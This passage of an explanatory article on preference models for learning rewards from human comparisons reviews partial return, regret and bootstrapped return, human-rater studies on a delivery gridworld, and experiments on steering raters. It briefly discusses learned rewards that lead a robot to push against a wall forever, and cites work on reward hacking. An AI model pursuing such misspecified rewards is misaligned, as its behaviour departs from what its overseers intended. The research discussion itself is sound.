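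| Comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | Some shaping; the scale of the rewards; rewards for steps the machine can never reach | Yes |
| The optimal advantages themselves | Any shaping; how the average reward for an action divides among its outcomes | Yes |

The last row matters for regret because regret is a sum of optimal advantages. Even exact knowledge of every advantage would not determine how an action's average reward is divided among its outcomes. This ambiguity makes no difference while the outcome probabilities stay the same, but Skalse and colleagues prove that it can leave the learned rewards almost unconstrained when those probabilities change.

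In the earlier gamble, for example, a prize of 11 and a loss of 10 average 0.5 at even odds, as do a prize of 1 and a loss of 0, and every regret is the same in both cases. Now suppose the machine moves somewhere with only a one in four chance of winning. The true average falls to −4.75, but a machine that had learned a prize of 1 and a loss of 0 would calculate an average of 0.25 and keep gambling. The machine could instead have learned the actual prize and loss from logistic comparisons of partial return over segments of different lengths. It could then calculate the new average and stop.

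## The study that tested both models on people

In a 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues tested both preference models on human raters. Computing a segment's partial return or regret requires knowing the reward function, so they invented a task, taught the raters its rewards and collected their comparisons. They then tested how well each model predicted the raters' choices, and how well a computer behaved after using each model to learn the rewards from those choices alone.

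### The delivery task

The task takes place on a map of 10 by 10 cells. A delivery van moves one cell at a time in any of four directions, and nothing happens at random.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The van reaches its destination, which ends the task | +50 |
| The van hits a sheep, which ends the task | −50 |
| The van moves onto white road | −1 |
| The van moves onto brick | −2 |
| The cell also has a coin | 1 more |
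| The cell also has a roadblock | 1 less |

A van that tries to drive into a house or off the map stays where it is and receives the penalty for the surface under it. Coins don't disappear, but a coin can at most cancel the penalty for the road, so the van can't accumulate reward by circling. The best plan from every cell ends at the destination.

The team described rewards to raters as dollars and said the aim was to maximise the van's financial outcome. Raters learned the rules by driving the van around practice maps, each covering one or two rules, and then drove it twice on the real map. Each rater then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long, by answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The team treated "same" as a tie and discarded "can't tell".

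The team recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept the data of 50. They excluded 58 people for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 for at least once preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The sheep rule doesn't obviously favour either model, because the loss of 50 falls inside the segment, so both models predict that raters will avoid it. The quiz may have helped the regret model, which assumes that raters can recognise good driving. However, the team designed the map so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route from most cells would not be, which makes that assumption harder to satisfy.

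The final dataset has 1,812 comparisons of 1,245 different pairs.

### Pairs that separate the models

The team deliberately included many pairs for which the two models favour different segments. Suppose the only route to the destination crosses three brick cells and then three white ones. In one segment, the van crosses the bricks. In the other, it drives three cells the wrong way on white road and will have to come back.

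| Segment | Partial return | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three brick cells toward the destination | −6 | 41 | 47 | 0 |
| Three white cells away from it | −3 | 41 | 38 | 6 |

With rewards in dollars, the partial return model gives the wrong turn a 95% chance of being preferred, and the regret model gives the bricks more than a 99% chance. Because the dataset has so many pairs like this, the difference between the models' results is probably larger than it would be for randomly chosen pairs.

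The team collected the comparisons in two batches, the first containing 1,437. When the team used only this batch to learn rewards, the partial return model produced driving far worse than random moves. The reason was the added constant discussed earlier. Both segments in every pair had the same number of moves before the task ended, so the answers contained no information about whether a move costs or earns money.

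The second batch was meant only to help the partial return model. In some of its pairs, only one segment ended the task. In others, both did but at different times, and the van earned nothing afterwards. This batch supplied the remaining 375 comparisons, though an appendix to the paper gives 311, which doesn't match the total. The results below use both batches unless stated otherwise, so the partial return model had help that it would not get from a typical set of equal-length segments.

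### How well each model predicts the choices

If raters judged by partial return alone, the change in value between a segment's start and end states would not affect their choices among pairs with the same difference in partial return. Knox and colleagues could test this at two differences, −1 and −2, where they had more than 30 comparisons and the regret model favoured the first segment in some pairs and the second in others. At both, the change in state value correlated with the raters' choices, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance was below 0.0001. Raters therefore paid some attention to where the van started or ended up, as well as to the money it made on the way.

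The team measured how well each model predicted the choices by its cross-entropy loss. They gave both models the true rewards and fitted only the scale of the rewards for each model, which sets how consistent the rater is assumed to be. They fitted the scale on nine tenths of the comparisons and measured the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested on every tenth.

The last column of the table shows how often a forecaster with the same loss would be right if they were equally confident about every pair and their confidence matched their accuracy. These percentages are not the models' measured accuracies.

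| Model | Loss | How often a forecaster with this loss would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 74% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 76% |

The regret model predicts people's answers clearly better than the partial return model, but neither predicts them very well. The partial return model's loss is about 11% lower than the loss from guessing, and the regret model's is about 17% lower. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because every "same" answer adds at least 0.693 to the total whatever the model predicts, and no model based only on the segments can predict both answers when two raters disagree about the same pair. We can't tell from the loss how much of the remainder is unavoidable and how much comes from people judging segments in a way that neither model describes.

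Occasional random answers don't seem to explain it. Knox and colleagues added an allowance for them to each model, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and fitted its size to the data, but every loss stayed the same to three decimal places.

The "three fitted weights" model is the general weighted score from earlier. Scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the fitted weights were:

| | V* at start | Partial return | V* at end |
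|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret model (no randomness) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights fitted to the raters | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

Raters gave almost full weight to where the van ended up but only about half weight to where it began. This puts them about halfway between the regret model and the expected return model, which ignores the start. Plausibly, people find it harder to adjust for the van's starting position than to notice where it ended up, but the data don't show whether this is the reason.

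The test also used the true optimal values, whereas Marklund and Van Roy would use the raters' own estimates. The raters had already driven around the small town, so their estimates may have been close enough to the true values that the two explanations would be hard to tell apart.

### Computing regret before the rewards are known

Predicting the choices was relatively simple because the team knew the rewards. Learning the rewards from the choices is harder because regret depends on the optimal policy, which in turn depends on the rewards. Solving the whole task again after every small adjustment to the estimated rewards would be slow.

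Knox and colleagues avoided this with successor features, a technique from earlier reinforcement learning research. The method relies on the reward being a weighted sum of known features. Here there are six, one for each kind of gain or cost in the task, and the computer has to learn their weights. It works as follows:

1. **Build a library of policies.** The team drew random weights, found the best policy for each set, and kept the policy if it was new. They stopped after 300 draws in a row produced nothing new. On the delivery map this gave 70. They removed any policy that was also optimal under the true rewards, so that the library would not contain the answer.
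2. **Count what each policy would encounter.** For each policy and each starting cell, the computer works out how much of each feature the van should expect to meet from then on, such as six white cells and one destination. These totals are the successor features. They don't depend on the weights, so the computer needs to calculate them only once.
3. **Value the policies under the current guess.** Multiplying the totals by the current weights gives the value of every policy in the library. The highest value at a state serves as the estimate of V*. Doing the same with the first action fixed gives an estimate of Q*.
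4. **Calculate regret and adjust the weights.** The computer subtracts Q* from V* for each move, adds up the results for each segment, and compares the model's predictions with the raters' answers. It then changes the weights to reduce the loss and returns to step 3.

For example, suppose the library has two policies for a van at a junction. Policy A crosses six white cells before the destination, and policy B crosses one white cell and three brick ones. The van's first move commits it to one route. The reward at the destination is the same for both routes, so the table omits it. Each white cell has a reward of −1, and the computer has to learn the reward for a brick cell.

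| Guessed cost of brick | Value of A | Value of B | Estimated V* | Regret of choosing A | Regret of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −10 | −6 | 0 | 4 |

When the guess changes from 1 to 3, the best route changes too. The computer works this out by multiplication instead of planning the journey again. If raters keep favouring the white route, the guess of 3 will fit their answers better.

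The estimate of V* can never be too high, because no policy in the library can beat the optimal one, but it can be too low if the library has no good policy for the current guess at the reward weights. The fitting procedure needs a smooth function, so it replaces the maximum with an average that depends almost entirely on the best policies. After learning the reward weights, the algorithm uses them to plan from scratch, so the final policy doesn't have to come from the library.

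The method is slower than fitting partial return, and its loss fell and then spiked repeatedly during training, so the team kept the weights that had achieved the lowest loss. A bigger difficulty is choosing which policies to put in the library for a complicated task, and which features to use when nobody knows what the reward depends on. Knox and colleagues suggest options such as taking policies from human demonstrations or learning the features with a neural network, but they tested the method only on small grids.

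### Learning from simulated raters

Before using the human answers, the team checked how much a computer could learn with each model if raters followed that model exactly. They generated 100 random delivery maps with different sizes, layouts and rewards. On each map, a simulated rater answered according to one of the models, and the computer used the same model to learn from the answers.

They scored the resulting policy on a scale where 0 equals the performance of random moves and 1 is optimal, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. The table shows on how many of 100 maps each model reached that level.

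| Comparisons | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 51 | 66 | 83 | 90 | 97 | 95 | 96 |
| Partial return | 41 | 52 | 73 | 80 | 86 | 90 | 91 |

Regret did better overall at every size, which fits the earlier theoretical argument that regret-based answers contain more information about the best behaviour. With 100 comparisons, 18 maps worked only with regret, but 8 worked only with partial return.

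Segment length also mattered. These segments had three moves. In a smaller test with error-free raters and segments of 20 moves, the two models did about equally well, because longer segments helped partial return much more than regret. Regret's advantage may therefore be smaller for systems that show raters longer segments.

The team also paired each kind of rater with the wrong learner. A learner that assumed partial return did better with regret-based answers than a learner that assumed regret did with answers based on partial return. Knox and colleagues aren't worried by this, because their human raters don't appear to judge by partial return, but it is a reason for caution about assuming regret in a task where nobody has checked how people judge.

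### Learning from the human answers

The team randomly divided the 1,812 human comparisons into equal parts and learned a separate reward function from each. The more parts they used, the less data each contained.

| Comparisons in each part | Result |
|---|---|
| About 180 or more | Both models always reached near-optimal driving |
| About 90, 36 or 18 | Regret reached near-optimal driving more often |

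With larger parts, regret still scored slightly higher in nearly every case. The differences were statistically significant for parts of every size the team tested except the smallest, where the p-value was 0.08. (They didn't run the test with fewer than five parts.)

The practical benefit of the regret model here is that it needs fewer comparisons. That could matter a lot when human answers are expensive, but in this task either model is good enough after 180 comparisons, which is the work of four or five raters. The computer also had only six numbers to learn, so the study can't show whether the saving would grow or shrink with a reward function that has thousands of parameters.

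The team then tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same costs and prizes. Regret did better than partial return with some amounts of data and about equally well with the others. With parts of about 360 comparisons, for instance, partial return fell short of near-optimal driving roughly twice as often as regret, even though both models had always succeeded on the original map. A reward function that works well enough on one map can evidently contain errors that matter on another.

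The models' scores differed most when the study left out pairs in which segments ended the task early. The partial return model then scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, and the regret model scored 0.999. This difference is weak evidence about how people judge. Partial return failed because the remaining pairs could not determine the constant, and it would have failed in the same way with simulated raters who followed it perfectly.

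The model with three fitted weights predicted the raters' choices best, but the regret model matched or beat it when the team used both to learn rewards. The regret model also matched or beat the expected return model.

### How far the result extends

These results come from one map and one kind of task. Since nothing on the map is random, they support change in expected return as much as regret. Given the earlier experiment on medical decisions, we can't safely assume that the raters were judging the driving rather than the result. A later experiment, by a team that included some of the same researchers, added randomness to the map to separate the two.

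The researchers also told the raters what the rewards were, because otherwise there would be no correct answer to compare the learned rewards with. This is unusual, since a person judging a robot's backflip, for example, has no list of rewards. Having one may have made it easier to add up the money in each segment, which would favour partial return. But the raters had also practised driving to the destination and been told to maximise the van's total earnings, which may have encouraged them to think about where the van should go next. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

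There is some evidence from new raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose team includes several of the same researchers, ran experiments on changing how people compare segments, each with an untreated control group. The first control group appears to be the 2022 data again, with the same total of 50 people, so it doesn't count as a replication. Another group of ten people compared segments from a different game, in which a spaceship has to reach Earth and the rewards are new. Their answers fitted the regret model well, and better than the answers of people trained to use partial return fitted the partial return model.

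That gives the regret model some support, but the evidence comes from a small group in a closely related study, and the spaceship also moves around a grid without randomness. No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison on human raters or published human data that favour partial return.

Indirect evidence comes from the reward functions that other systems have learned. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that the rewards Christiano and colleagues learned from people in 2017 partly reflected reward that was still to come. One would expect this if raters considered what would happen after the clip, but the algorithm was designed as if they didn't. However, several models that count future reward would produce the same result, so it is stronger evidence against pure partial return than for regret.

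### Earlier studies of how people teach

Researchers had reasons to doubt the partial return assumption well before 2022, from experiments with a different kind of feedback, in which a person rewards or punishes a learner while watching it act.

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative rewards. Many people used the rewards to guide the robot's next action as well as to respond to its last one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm would misinterpret the guidance because it treats every reward as a response to past actions.

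Mark Ho and colleagues studied the question more directly in 2015 and 2019. They tested whether people who reward a learner are giving it something to collect, as the usual algorithms assume, or telling it whether an action was right. The experiments strongly favoured the second explanation. For example, people would praise a learner for each correct step along a path but punish it too little for stepping back. A learner that only maximized reward could then do better by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

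James MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that feedback also depends on what the learner usually does. People praised the same behaviour more if the learner had been doing worse before. The team's algorithm, COACH, therefore treats a person's feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the learner would normally do.

These studies fit the broad idea that people judge actions against alternatives, but they don't confirm the regret formula. The people in them were teaching a learner live and wanted to change its behaviour, whereas a rater in the delivery task only has to pick one of two segments. COACH also compares actions with the learner's current policy, while regret compares them with the best possible one. A clumsy but improving learner can therefore earn praise under COACH, even though the best score any action can get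 under regret is zero.

### Regret as a standard for simulated raters

Many studies use simulated raters that favour the segment with more reward, because collecting thousands of human answers would cost too much. If people judge segments by regret instead, a method that works well with simulated raters may work less well with real ones.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use comparisons to correct a badly written reward function. They test their method on simulated traffic, insulin treatment and pandemic lockdowns, as well as a small gridworld. Citing the delivery study, they argue that simulated answers about segments should follow regret. But calculating regret in most of these tasks would take an enormous amount of computation, so their simulated raters compare whole trajectories by total reward instead.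 The trajectories start and end in the same state, which they say makes total reward equivalent to change in expected return.

The drawback is that the learner has to work out which part of a very long trajectory determined the preference. One insulin trajectory, for example, has 5,760 steps.

In part of their theory, they do assume a rater who judges whole trajectories by regret and never makes a mistake. With some further assumptions, they prove that once the policy stops changing from one round of corrections to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy used for comparison. They acknowledge that the assumption about the rater is strong, since the human evidence concerns short segments and people may not judge whole trajectories by regret.

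They also mention two 2026 papers which argue that regret may represent human judgement better if measured against the policy that produced the behaviour instead of the optimal policy. That would bring it closer to the standard MacGlashan's trainers seemed to use. The delivery study can't show whether this is right, because it measured regret only against the optimal policy.

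## Changing how people compare through training and wording

When raters don't judge the way a preference model assumes, researchers usually look for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead kept the model and changed how the raters compare. They aimed to change only the score people use to turn their goals into a choice, not the goals themselves. Even researchers who knew exactly how people judge might want them to judge differently, because some preference models are easier to compute, need less data or have better theoretical guarantees.

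The team ran three experiments in 2025 and added two in a 2026 revision. Across the five experiments, they showed raters the scores, trained raters to calculate them, tested trained raters in a new game, changed only the wording of the question, and changed the wording again on a map with random events. They randomly assigned raters to a control group or to a group they tried to steer toward one model. Everyone learned the rewards first, as in the 2022 delivery study.

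The table covers the four experiments without randomness. It gives the percentage of answers that matched an error-free version of each model, which always picks the segment with the better score.

| Experiment | Partial return: control group | Partial return: steered group | Regret: control group | Regret: steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
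| Training | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New wording only | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Each experiment had one control group, which the team compared with both models. Raters could also answer "same", so guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50%.

### Putting the scores on screen

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return on screen, labelled "score". Another 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the two amounts used to calculate it: the most the van could have earned from the start, and the most it could still earn in total after the moves shown. The 42 people in the control group saw only the two segments. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?"

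Nobody told the raters to use the numbers, but about 75% of answers in each steered group matched the intended model. Both effects were statistically significant (p < 0.01).

This experiment was a proof of concept, since an interface can display a segment's regret only if somebody already knows the rewards. The rewards are often known in simulations. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot task with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a "soft reference". The delivery results suggest that such a number could influence the answers even if raters are free to ignore it.

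### Training raters to calculate a score

The second experiment had ten people per group, and every group judged the same 500 pairs, 50 per person. Both segments in a pair started in the same place.

One group learned to calculate the "score so far", which is partial return. The other learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus the most the van could still earn. When segments share a starting state, this second score ranks them the same way regret does. Both groups practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on 12 of them. The instructions also covered what to ignore. For example, the team told the partial return group not to choose a path because the van "looks like it might achieve a higher score in the future".

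The questions differed too. The team asked the partial return group "which path has the highest score so far?", the regret group "which path has the highest biggest possible final score", and the control group "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of training and wording.

Both steered groups again reached about 75%, and both effects were significant (p < 0.01). The regret group's increase was smaller, since 69% of the control group's answers already matched regret.

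The team replaced raters who failed checks like those in the 2022 study. They excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may therefore have helped people understand the task, in addition to changing how they compared segments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubt that better understanding explains much of the effect. They argue that it should have made answers fit both models better, but each model best fitted the answers of the group trained to use it. However, the regret group's answers also fitted partial return somewhat better than the control group's did.

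Afterwards, the raters reported how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Many raters in the partial return group were evidently applying a rule they didn't fully accept. That is harmless when the researchers supply the rewards, but if raters were judging by their own values, it would be harder to tell whether training had changed those values or only how raters expressed them.

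### Taking the training to a new game

In practice, a team would have to train raters on a task with known rewards and then collect comparisons on one where the rewards are unknown. The third experiment partly imitates this. Ten new people per group had the same training with the delivery van and then compared segments from the spaceship game. Each move in that game gives a reward of −5, or −15 through an asteroid field, and reaching Earth gives +50. The researchers still taught everyone the new rewards, so the raters never had to rely on their own values.

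Partial return training carried over well. After it, 86% of answers matched the model, compared with 60% in the control group. Regret training had no measurable effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4, and the partial return group rated it at 1.2. The regret group also rated themselves lower at working out their score, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0 for the partial return group. Both differences were significant, but neither difference appeared when people were trained and tested in the same game.

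Fatigue is a reasonable guess, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the wider possibility that changes in raters' condition as they work systematically distort their answers. But a rating of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, so the calculation may have been too hard. There was also little room for improvement, since the control group already matched regret 73% of the time and no group steered toward regret in any experiment got above 76%. The team suggests teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead, since untrained raters seem to do something like it without calculating.

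### Changing only the question

The fourth experiment returned to the delivery map and had nine people per group. The groups differed only in the question they answered:

| Group | Question |
|---|---|
| Control | "Which path do you prefer?" |
| Partial return | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" |
| Regret | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" |

The researchers proposed the wordings themselves and chose between them by vote. One rejected wording, "Which path would be better if the task ended after the path?", arguably describes partial return more precisely than the one they chose.

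Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return from 55% to 65%, an effect that was significant (p < 0.05) but smaller than that of training. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference. Raters asked about immediate outcomes still seemed to consider where the van ended up.

Rewording a question is the easiest of the methods to use in practice because it takes almost no effort and doesn't require anyone to know the rewards. The evidence for it is weak, though. The team excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, and the significance tests treat every comparison as a separate observation even though each group's answers came from nine people.

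### Better fit and better rewards

Steering raters is meant to help a computer learn the right rewards. The team therefore used the target model to learn a reward function from each group's answers, and checked how often that function led to near-optimal behaviour. The table compares the steered groups with their control groups.

| Experiment | Target model | Fit to the target model | Learned reward |
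|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on screen | Partial return | Better | Better, except a tie with the most data |
| Scores on screen | Regret | Better | Better |
| Training | Partial return | Better | Poor |
| Training | Regret | Better | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Better | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No clear change | Better |
| New wording only | Partial return | Slightly better | Better |
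| New wording only | Regret | No clear change | Better |

The poor result came from raters who had followed their training, and their answers fitted partial return well. But answers based on partial return can't reveal a constant added to every reward unless some segments end early. For the 2022 study, the researchers had picked pairs with such segments by hand. Here they generated segments from random moves to be more realistic, and only 72 of the 500 pairs had a segment that ended early.

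To check this explanation, the team added 50 pairs in which one segment reached the destination and the other didn't end, with answers calculated from the true rewards. The partial return learner then succeeded more often with every group's data and at every data size, so the missing pairs were at least part of the problem. The regret learner's results barely changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also reported in the first version of the paper that, with larger training sets, the partial return learner did better with answers from the regret group than with answers from people trained to use partial return.

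The same weakness makes the first experiment's success harder to interpret. Pairs from the second batch, in which a segment ended early, made up about 46% of the partial return group's data but only 21% of the control group's, so the learner may have done better with the partial return group's data partly because it included more of the pairs the learner needed.

In two experiments, steering toward regret improved the learned reward without a clear improvement in fit. The team counts both as successes, but judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a significance test. With only nine or ten people per group, the differences could easily reflect who happened to be in each group.

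### Regret in the untrained groups

These experiments suggest that how much people rely on regret can change. People who knew the same rewards and saw the same map matched partial return 54% or 76% of the time, depending on their training and the question they were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite recent work that treats collecting preferences as survey design, in which the answers depend partly on how researchers ask.

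The 2022 finding may also have depended on such details. The first experiment's control group, which appears to consist of the 2022 raters, answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" That wording could encourage people to judge decisions. According to an appendix, everyone in that experiment, including the control group, also saw the "opportunity cost" while practising. The original raters may therefore have had some exposure to regret before they compared any trajectories.

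The three later control groups are better evidence. The 29 people in them were asked the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", and the only score they saw while practising on the delivery map was partial return. If that influenced them, it should have pushed them toward partial return, yet 69% to 73% of their answers matched regret and only 54% to 60% matched partial return. Two of these groups used the same procedure and pairs with different people, and their results were within about a percentage point of each other.

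People therefore do tend to compare by regret, at least when they have practised a task and know its rewards. The strength of this tendency depends on the measure. In the spaceship game, untrained raters fit regret more closely than raters trained on partial return when fit is measured by cross-entropy loss, but the trained raters have a higher percentage of matching answers, at 86% against 73%. Ties may explain this, since an error-free model can match an answer of "same", while the loss always counts such an answer as partly wrong.

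The later control groups also can't show that people measure how far a segment falls short of the best one. Both segments in each pair started in the same place, so the expected return model, which doesn't depend on the start, would predict the same answers as regret. The evidence that untrained people look beyond the end of the segment is much stronger than the evidence that they judge decisions instead of results.

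### Decisions or results

The fifth experiment added random tunnels like those in the earlier example to the delivery map, so that regret and change in expected return could favour different segments. Entering a tunnel carries no extra penalty, and it is a good gamble far from the destination but a bad one close to it.

Ten people per group compared segments. The team again asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" It asked a third group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage them to judge by change in expected return.

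| Model | Control group | Group steered toward this model |
|---|---|---|
| Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Neither question significantly changed how well answers fit its intended model. Unexpectedly, the question meant to encourage comparisons by change in expected return made answers fit the regret model significantly better, as measured by cross-entropy loss. That question also led to better learned rewards when the learning algorithm used the change in expected return model. The decision-making question improved learning with the regret model only with larger amounts of data.

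The control group's answers also don't show how people judge. They matched change in expected return more often than regret, but only by about ten answers in 500. The two models can disagree only when a van enters a tunnel, and because the team generated the segments from random moves, that may not have happened in many pairs. A more decisive test would use pairs on which the two models disagree, as the 2022 study did for regret and partial return.

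## When raters are wrong about the world or the agent

Everyone in the delivery experiments had practised driving the van, so they knew roughly which moves were sensible. Raters often know less. Someone comparing clips of a robot in an unfamiliar warehouse may misjudge where a corridor leads, or how well the robot will perform there. If a rater who judges by regret is wrong about which action was best, their answers reflect that mistake as well as their preferences.

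### A rater who thinks the grid wraps around

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the problem with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. The robot moves on a grid with a wall at the edge, but the rater thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right.

Suppose the grid is a single row of cells numbered 0 to 5. The treasure is in cell 5, the robot starts in cell 1, and each step has a reward of −1. In one segment the robot moves one step left, and in the other it moves two steps right.

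| Segment | Partial return | Regret with a wall | Regret if the grid wrapped around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to cell 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, to cell 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A rater who judges by regret and knows about the wall picks the right-hand route 88% of the time, while one who is mistaken about the wall picks the left-hand route 88% of the time, even though both want the same thing. The partial return model can't explain this disagreement, because it predicts that raters pick the left-hand route 73% of the time whatever they believe.

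Now suppose the learner's model of the world includes the wall, and the learner treats the rater as knowing about it too. To explain why the rater prefers moving left despite the wall, it fits a reward function that places something valuable at the left end. The robot it trains will go to the wall and keep pushing against it. This error can't be detected from the data, because some reward function reproduces the mistaken rater's choices perfectly.

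### Fitting goals and beliefs separately

Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

V has no star because it is the rater's estimate of the reward still to come, which may be wrong. The learner fits two functions to the comparisons, r for the goal and V for the rater's expectations, using the usual cross-entropy loss. It then plans using only r.

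In the example, the mistaken rater thinks the treasure is one step from cell 0 and two steps from cell 3. The left segment therefore scores −1 − 1 = −2, and the right segment −2 − 2 = −4. The rater still prefers going left, but the learner can now attribute that preference to a high V at cell 0 rather than to a reward there.

The learner can tell r and V apart by using comparisons between segments that end in the same state. If one segment goes from cell 1 to cell 0 and another goes from cell 2 to cell 0, V(0) cancels. The rater picks the shorter one 73% of the time, whatever they think lies beyond cell 0, which shows that each step has a reward of −1. The rest of the rater's preference for reaching cell 0 must come from V. Similarly, in chess, a rater may favour most clips in which the opponent loses the queen, but the learner should conclude that the rater expects this to lead to a win,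 and that only the win has a reward.

### The axioms and the Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if two axioms hold:

1. **The rater's goal fits some reward function.** Given two lotteries over trajectories that never end, the rater prefers the one with more expected reward in the long run.
2. **The rater judges a segment by the future they imagine after it.** The rater has some policy and some transition probabilities in mind, right or wrong. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the endless future that they imagine following it. In that imagined future, the starting point must eventually stop mattering.

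Under the Alignment Theorem, some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the rater's preferences between segments, and in any such pair, r ranks the endless lotteries as the rater would. The rater's false beliefs affect V but change r only by a constant, which depends on the average reward the rater expects per step. Adding a constant to r doesn't change the ranking in a task that never ends.

The proof relies on segments that share an end state. To find the size of a reward, it compares a long segment that repeats one step with an equally long one that mixes the best and worst steps. If the rater is indifferent when 60% of the steps in the mixture are the best kind, the repeated step's reward lies 60% of the way from the worst step's reward to the best step's. Long segments replace the lotteries used earlier, and the rater doesn't need to make informative mistakes.

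This requires comparisons of segments of every length. Some of the sequences may be impossible in the real task, such as one that repeats a step many times and then jumps to the shared end state. The theorem therefore shows that the information exists in principle, but gives little indication of how many ordinary clips a learner would need.

### How much data it takes

Marklund and Van Roy simulated a robot on a 5 by 5 grid and two raters with the same goal, a reward of 1 in the top right corner and 0 everywhere else. One rater knew the walls were solid. The other thought the grid wrapped around, and so placed a high value on all the corners, since each seemed close to the goal. Both chose between randomly generated segments of length three, with probabilities that followed the logistic curve.

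The learner recovered the shared goal from either rater's answers. It took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the root mean squared error in the rewards down to 0.1, on a scale where the true rewards run from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a grid with 25 rewards and 25 values to learn. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 15,000 comparisons would take 12 to 21 hours.

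The researchers deliberately made this problem hard by removing all pairs of segments that ended in the same state. Learning was faster when every segment ended in the same state. It was much slower when they multiplied one rater's values by 2, 4 or 8, because the values then influenced the choices more than the rewards did. Pairs with a shared end state helped most in those cases. A team that can choose which segments to show raters could use such pairs, but on a real robot it may be hard to find many segments that end in exactly the same state.

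### Which learner recovers the goal

Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens when the learner assumes the wrong preference model. The table shows whether a learner with unlimited data is sure to find rewards that match the rater's goal. The results for raters who judge by regret assume that the learner knows how the world really works.

| How the rater chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
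|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can easily handle raters who judge by partial return, because it can set V to zero everywhere. When raters judge by regret and have correct beliefs, learners that assume partial return or bootstrapped return will learn the advantages as if they were rewards. Using advantages as rewards ranks policies correctly in the same world, but it causes other problems.

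A learner that assumes raters compare partial returns can infer the wrong rewards from a rater who compares bootstrapped returns, even if the rater's value estimates are correct. Suppose action A has a reward of 0 and action B has a reward of 0.5. In the clips, A leads to a state the rater values at 1, and B to one valued at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so the rater picks A 82% of the time. If the data contain enough such pairs, the learner will infer that A has the higher reward. Marklund and colleagues later showed that this kind of mistake can cause severe misalignment.

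An example world from Marklund and Van Roy helps explain why regret-based learning fails with partial-return raters. It has two states, good and bad, and two actions, staying and moving to the other state. Suppose staying in the good state has a reward of −0.1, moving out of it has a reward of 0, and either action in the bad state has a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay in the good state, because staying for two steps gives a total reward of −0.2, while moving out and straight back gives −1.

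Suppose the rater compares the two actions in the good state:

- Judging by partial return, the rater picks moving about 52% of the time, because 0 is slightly more than −0.1.
- A learner that assumes regret takes this to mean that moving is the better decision, all things considered.
- It therefore leaves the good state whenever it is there. Even if it always comes straight back, it loses 0.5 per step on average instead of 0.1.

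A learner that assumed partial return would treat the same answer as information about the reward for a single step. It would learn from other comparisons that every action in the bad state carries a penalty of 1, and then conclude that staying is better.

If people judge by regret while holding false beliefs, switching the learner to bootstrapped return won't recover their goal (third row of the table). Suppose the mistaken rater watches the robot push against the left wall ten times. If they judge by regret, they give every push a perfect score, because they believe that moving left is the best action there. If they judge by bootstrapped return, they subtract 1 for each wasted step, and only these answers show that pushing against the wall has no value in itself.

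### What bootstrapped return costs

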